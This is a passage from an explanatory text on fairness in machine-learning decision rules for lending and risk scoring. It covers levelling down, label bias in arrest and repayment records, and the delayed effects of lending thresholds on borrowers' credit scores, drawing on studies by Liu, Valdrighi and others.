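These floors assume that the lender can afford more loans. It makes 525 loans under the first two rules in the table, but would need to make 585 and 625 under the floors. If it has money for only 525, it can help group 0 only by refusing people in group 1. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept a loss for one group when it is necessary to help another, so whether a given pair of thresholds counts as levelling down can depend on the lender's budget.

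Raising group 1's threshold can also protect some people in group 0 from default. Under the higher floor, the lender has to accept lower scores in group 0 to match group 1's original rate, and 60 more people in group 0 default, compared with 34 more under the most accurate parity rule.

Outside machine learning, levelling down, or making everyone equally worse off, has served opposite purposes. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered same-sex marriage, and the gay and lesbian community saw this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore accept that levelling down can be justified as a means to a further goal, such as removing an entrenched advantage, but object that people who build fair classifiers rarely give such a reason.

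### When the recorded outcomes are biased

So far we have assumed that the records correctly show who repaid or reoffended. But court records show arrests rather than crimes. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a Black offender is more likely to be arrested than a white offender who commits the same crime. A model trained on arrests will then understate the risk of white defendants relative to Black ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias.

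Tuning thresholds to such records can make a rule less fair. Suppose 100 past borrowers in group 0 repaid, and a new rule would approve 73 of them, the same rate as in group 1. If the records wrongly list 20 of the other 27 as defaulters, group 0's rate appears to be 73 out of 80, or 91%. Tuning for equal opportunity would then raise group 0's threshold, although the true rates were already equal.

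The error in the measured rates depends on which records are wrong. If the 20 mislabelled people were a random fifth of the repayers, the recorded true positive rate would still be about 73%. The false positive rate would still be wrong, because some of the approved people recorded as defaulters had repaid.

Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use outcomes to measure the gap. In lending simulations with biased labels, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that group-specific thresholds still equalised acceptance rates, while attempts to enforce any other fairness measure failed. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider demographic parity suitable where past data are probably prejudiced and nobody agrees on the correct outcomes. But the scores still inherit the bias, so the lender may choose the wrong people within a group or set the common rate too low.

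Label bias can be large and hard to detect. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) relabelled some positive cases in the disadvantaged group as negative before training. This affected fairness much more than having few people from that group in the data, and it mainly changed the group's true positive rate. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that mark which pixels belong to an object. On CelebA, as label corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the measured performance gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, but the gap measured against the correct labels rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

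Keeping a single threshold does not solve the problem of biased records, because the scores come from those same records. Corbett-Davies and colleagues are less concerned about biased records when the model predicts serious crimes instead of minor offences. They cite evidence that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences matches what victims report.

### What happens to borrowers later

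A loan also affects the borrower's next application. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models one round of this effect. A borrower who repays gains credit score points, one who defaults loses more, and a refused applicant's score stays the same. The lender sets its thresholds to maximise profit, with or without a fairness requirement, and the model tracks the average score in the disadvantaged group.

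In one lending simulation, repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises the borrower's score on average if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even only when the chance of repayment is 80%. Borrowers whose chance of repayment is between two thirds and 80% would benefit on average from loans that would lose the lender money.

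An invented group of 100 people shows what happens as the threshold falls:

| Approved in total | Chance of repaying, newest borrowers | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | +21 |
| 60 | 75% | +25 |
| 80 | 50% | +17 |
| 100 | 10% | −8 |

A lender that cares only about profit stops at 40. Going on to 60 helps the group. At 80, the group gains less than it would have without a fairness requirement, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 100, its average score falls, which they call active harm.

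Where a fairness requirement falls on this curve depends on the data. Demographic parity is most likely to overshoot when the disadvantaged group is small, because the common selection rate then stays close to the majority's. Equal opportunity can overshoot too. If the disadvantaged group already had the higher true positive rate, equal opportunity can instead lead the lender to approve fewer people in that group than before.

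Liu and colleagues ran the model on about 300,000 credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity changed it by about as much as profit maximisation did. When they made the lender more cautious by assuming that a default cost ten times the profit on a repaid loan, neither requirement lowered the average.

Biased records make this result more favourable to fairness requirements. If the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it starts out lending the group too little, so the threshold can fall further before the extra loans do harm.

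Liu and colleagues also suggest that the lender choose the threshold that raises the disadvantaged group's average score most, within a limit on lost profit. This requires a good forecast of how loans affect borrowers.

A lower threshold may even make the lender money later, according to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026). A first loan to an applicant at the lender's break-even point earns nothing on average. If the borrower repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable. If they default, the lender can refuse their next application and lose nothing more. An applicant who is refused the first loan is no more profitable when they apply again.

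Valdrighi and colleagues compared rules that give different weights to fairness, testing each on the population it would create. When fairness means improving the position of the worst-off group, putting more weight on it never raises any group's threshold, much like setting a minimum rate. If refused applicants cost the lender nothing and repayment raises scores, some fairer rule then benefits the lender, the worst-off group or both, and harms neither, compared with a rule that puts little or no weight on fairness. When fairness means closing the gap between groups, the lender may also refuse profitable borrowers in the advantaged group, and it gains overall only if its gains from the other group exceed that loss.

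A gain for the lender is not always good for borrowers. If the lender measures success by how few errors it makes rather than by profit, it can gain when people default, because their lower scores make them easier to classify.

The two papers are compatible because they concern shifts of different sizes. Valdrighi and colleagues prove a benefit from small reductions near the lender's break-even point, while the harm Liu and colleagues found comes from large ones. With the score changes Liu and colleagues assumed, lowering the threshold from 80% towards 67% helps the new borrowers on average, and going below 67% hurts them. Both papers assume how far scores rise and fall after a loan. A lender could estimate these figures by following its own borrowers, including those it approves only because the threshold moved.
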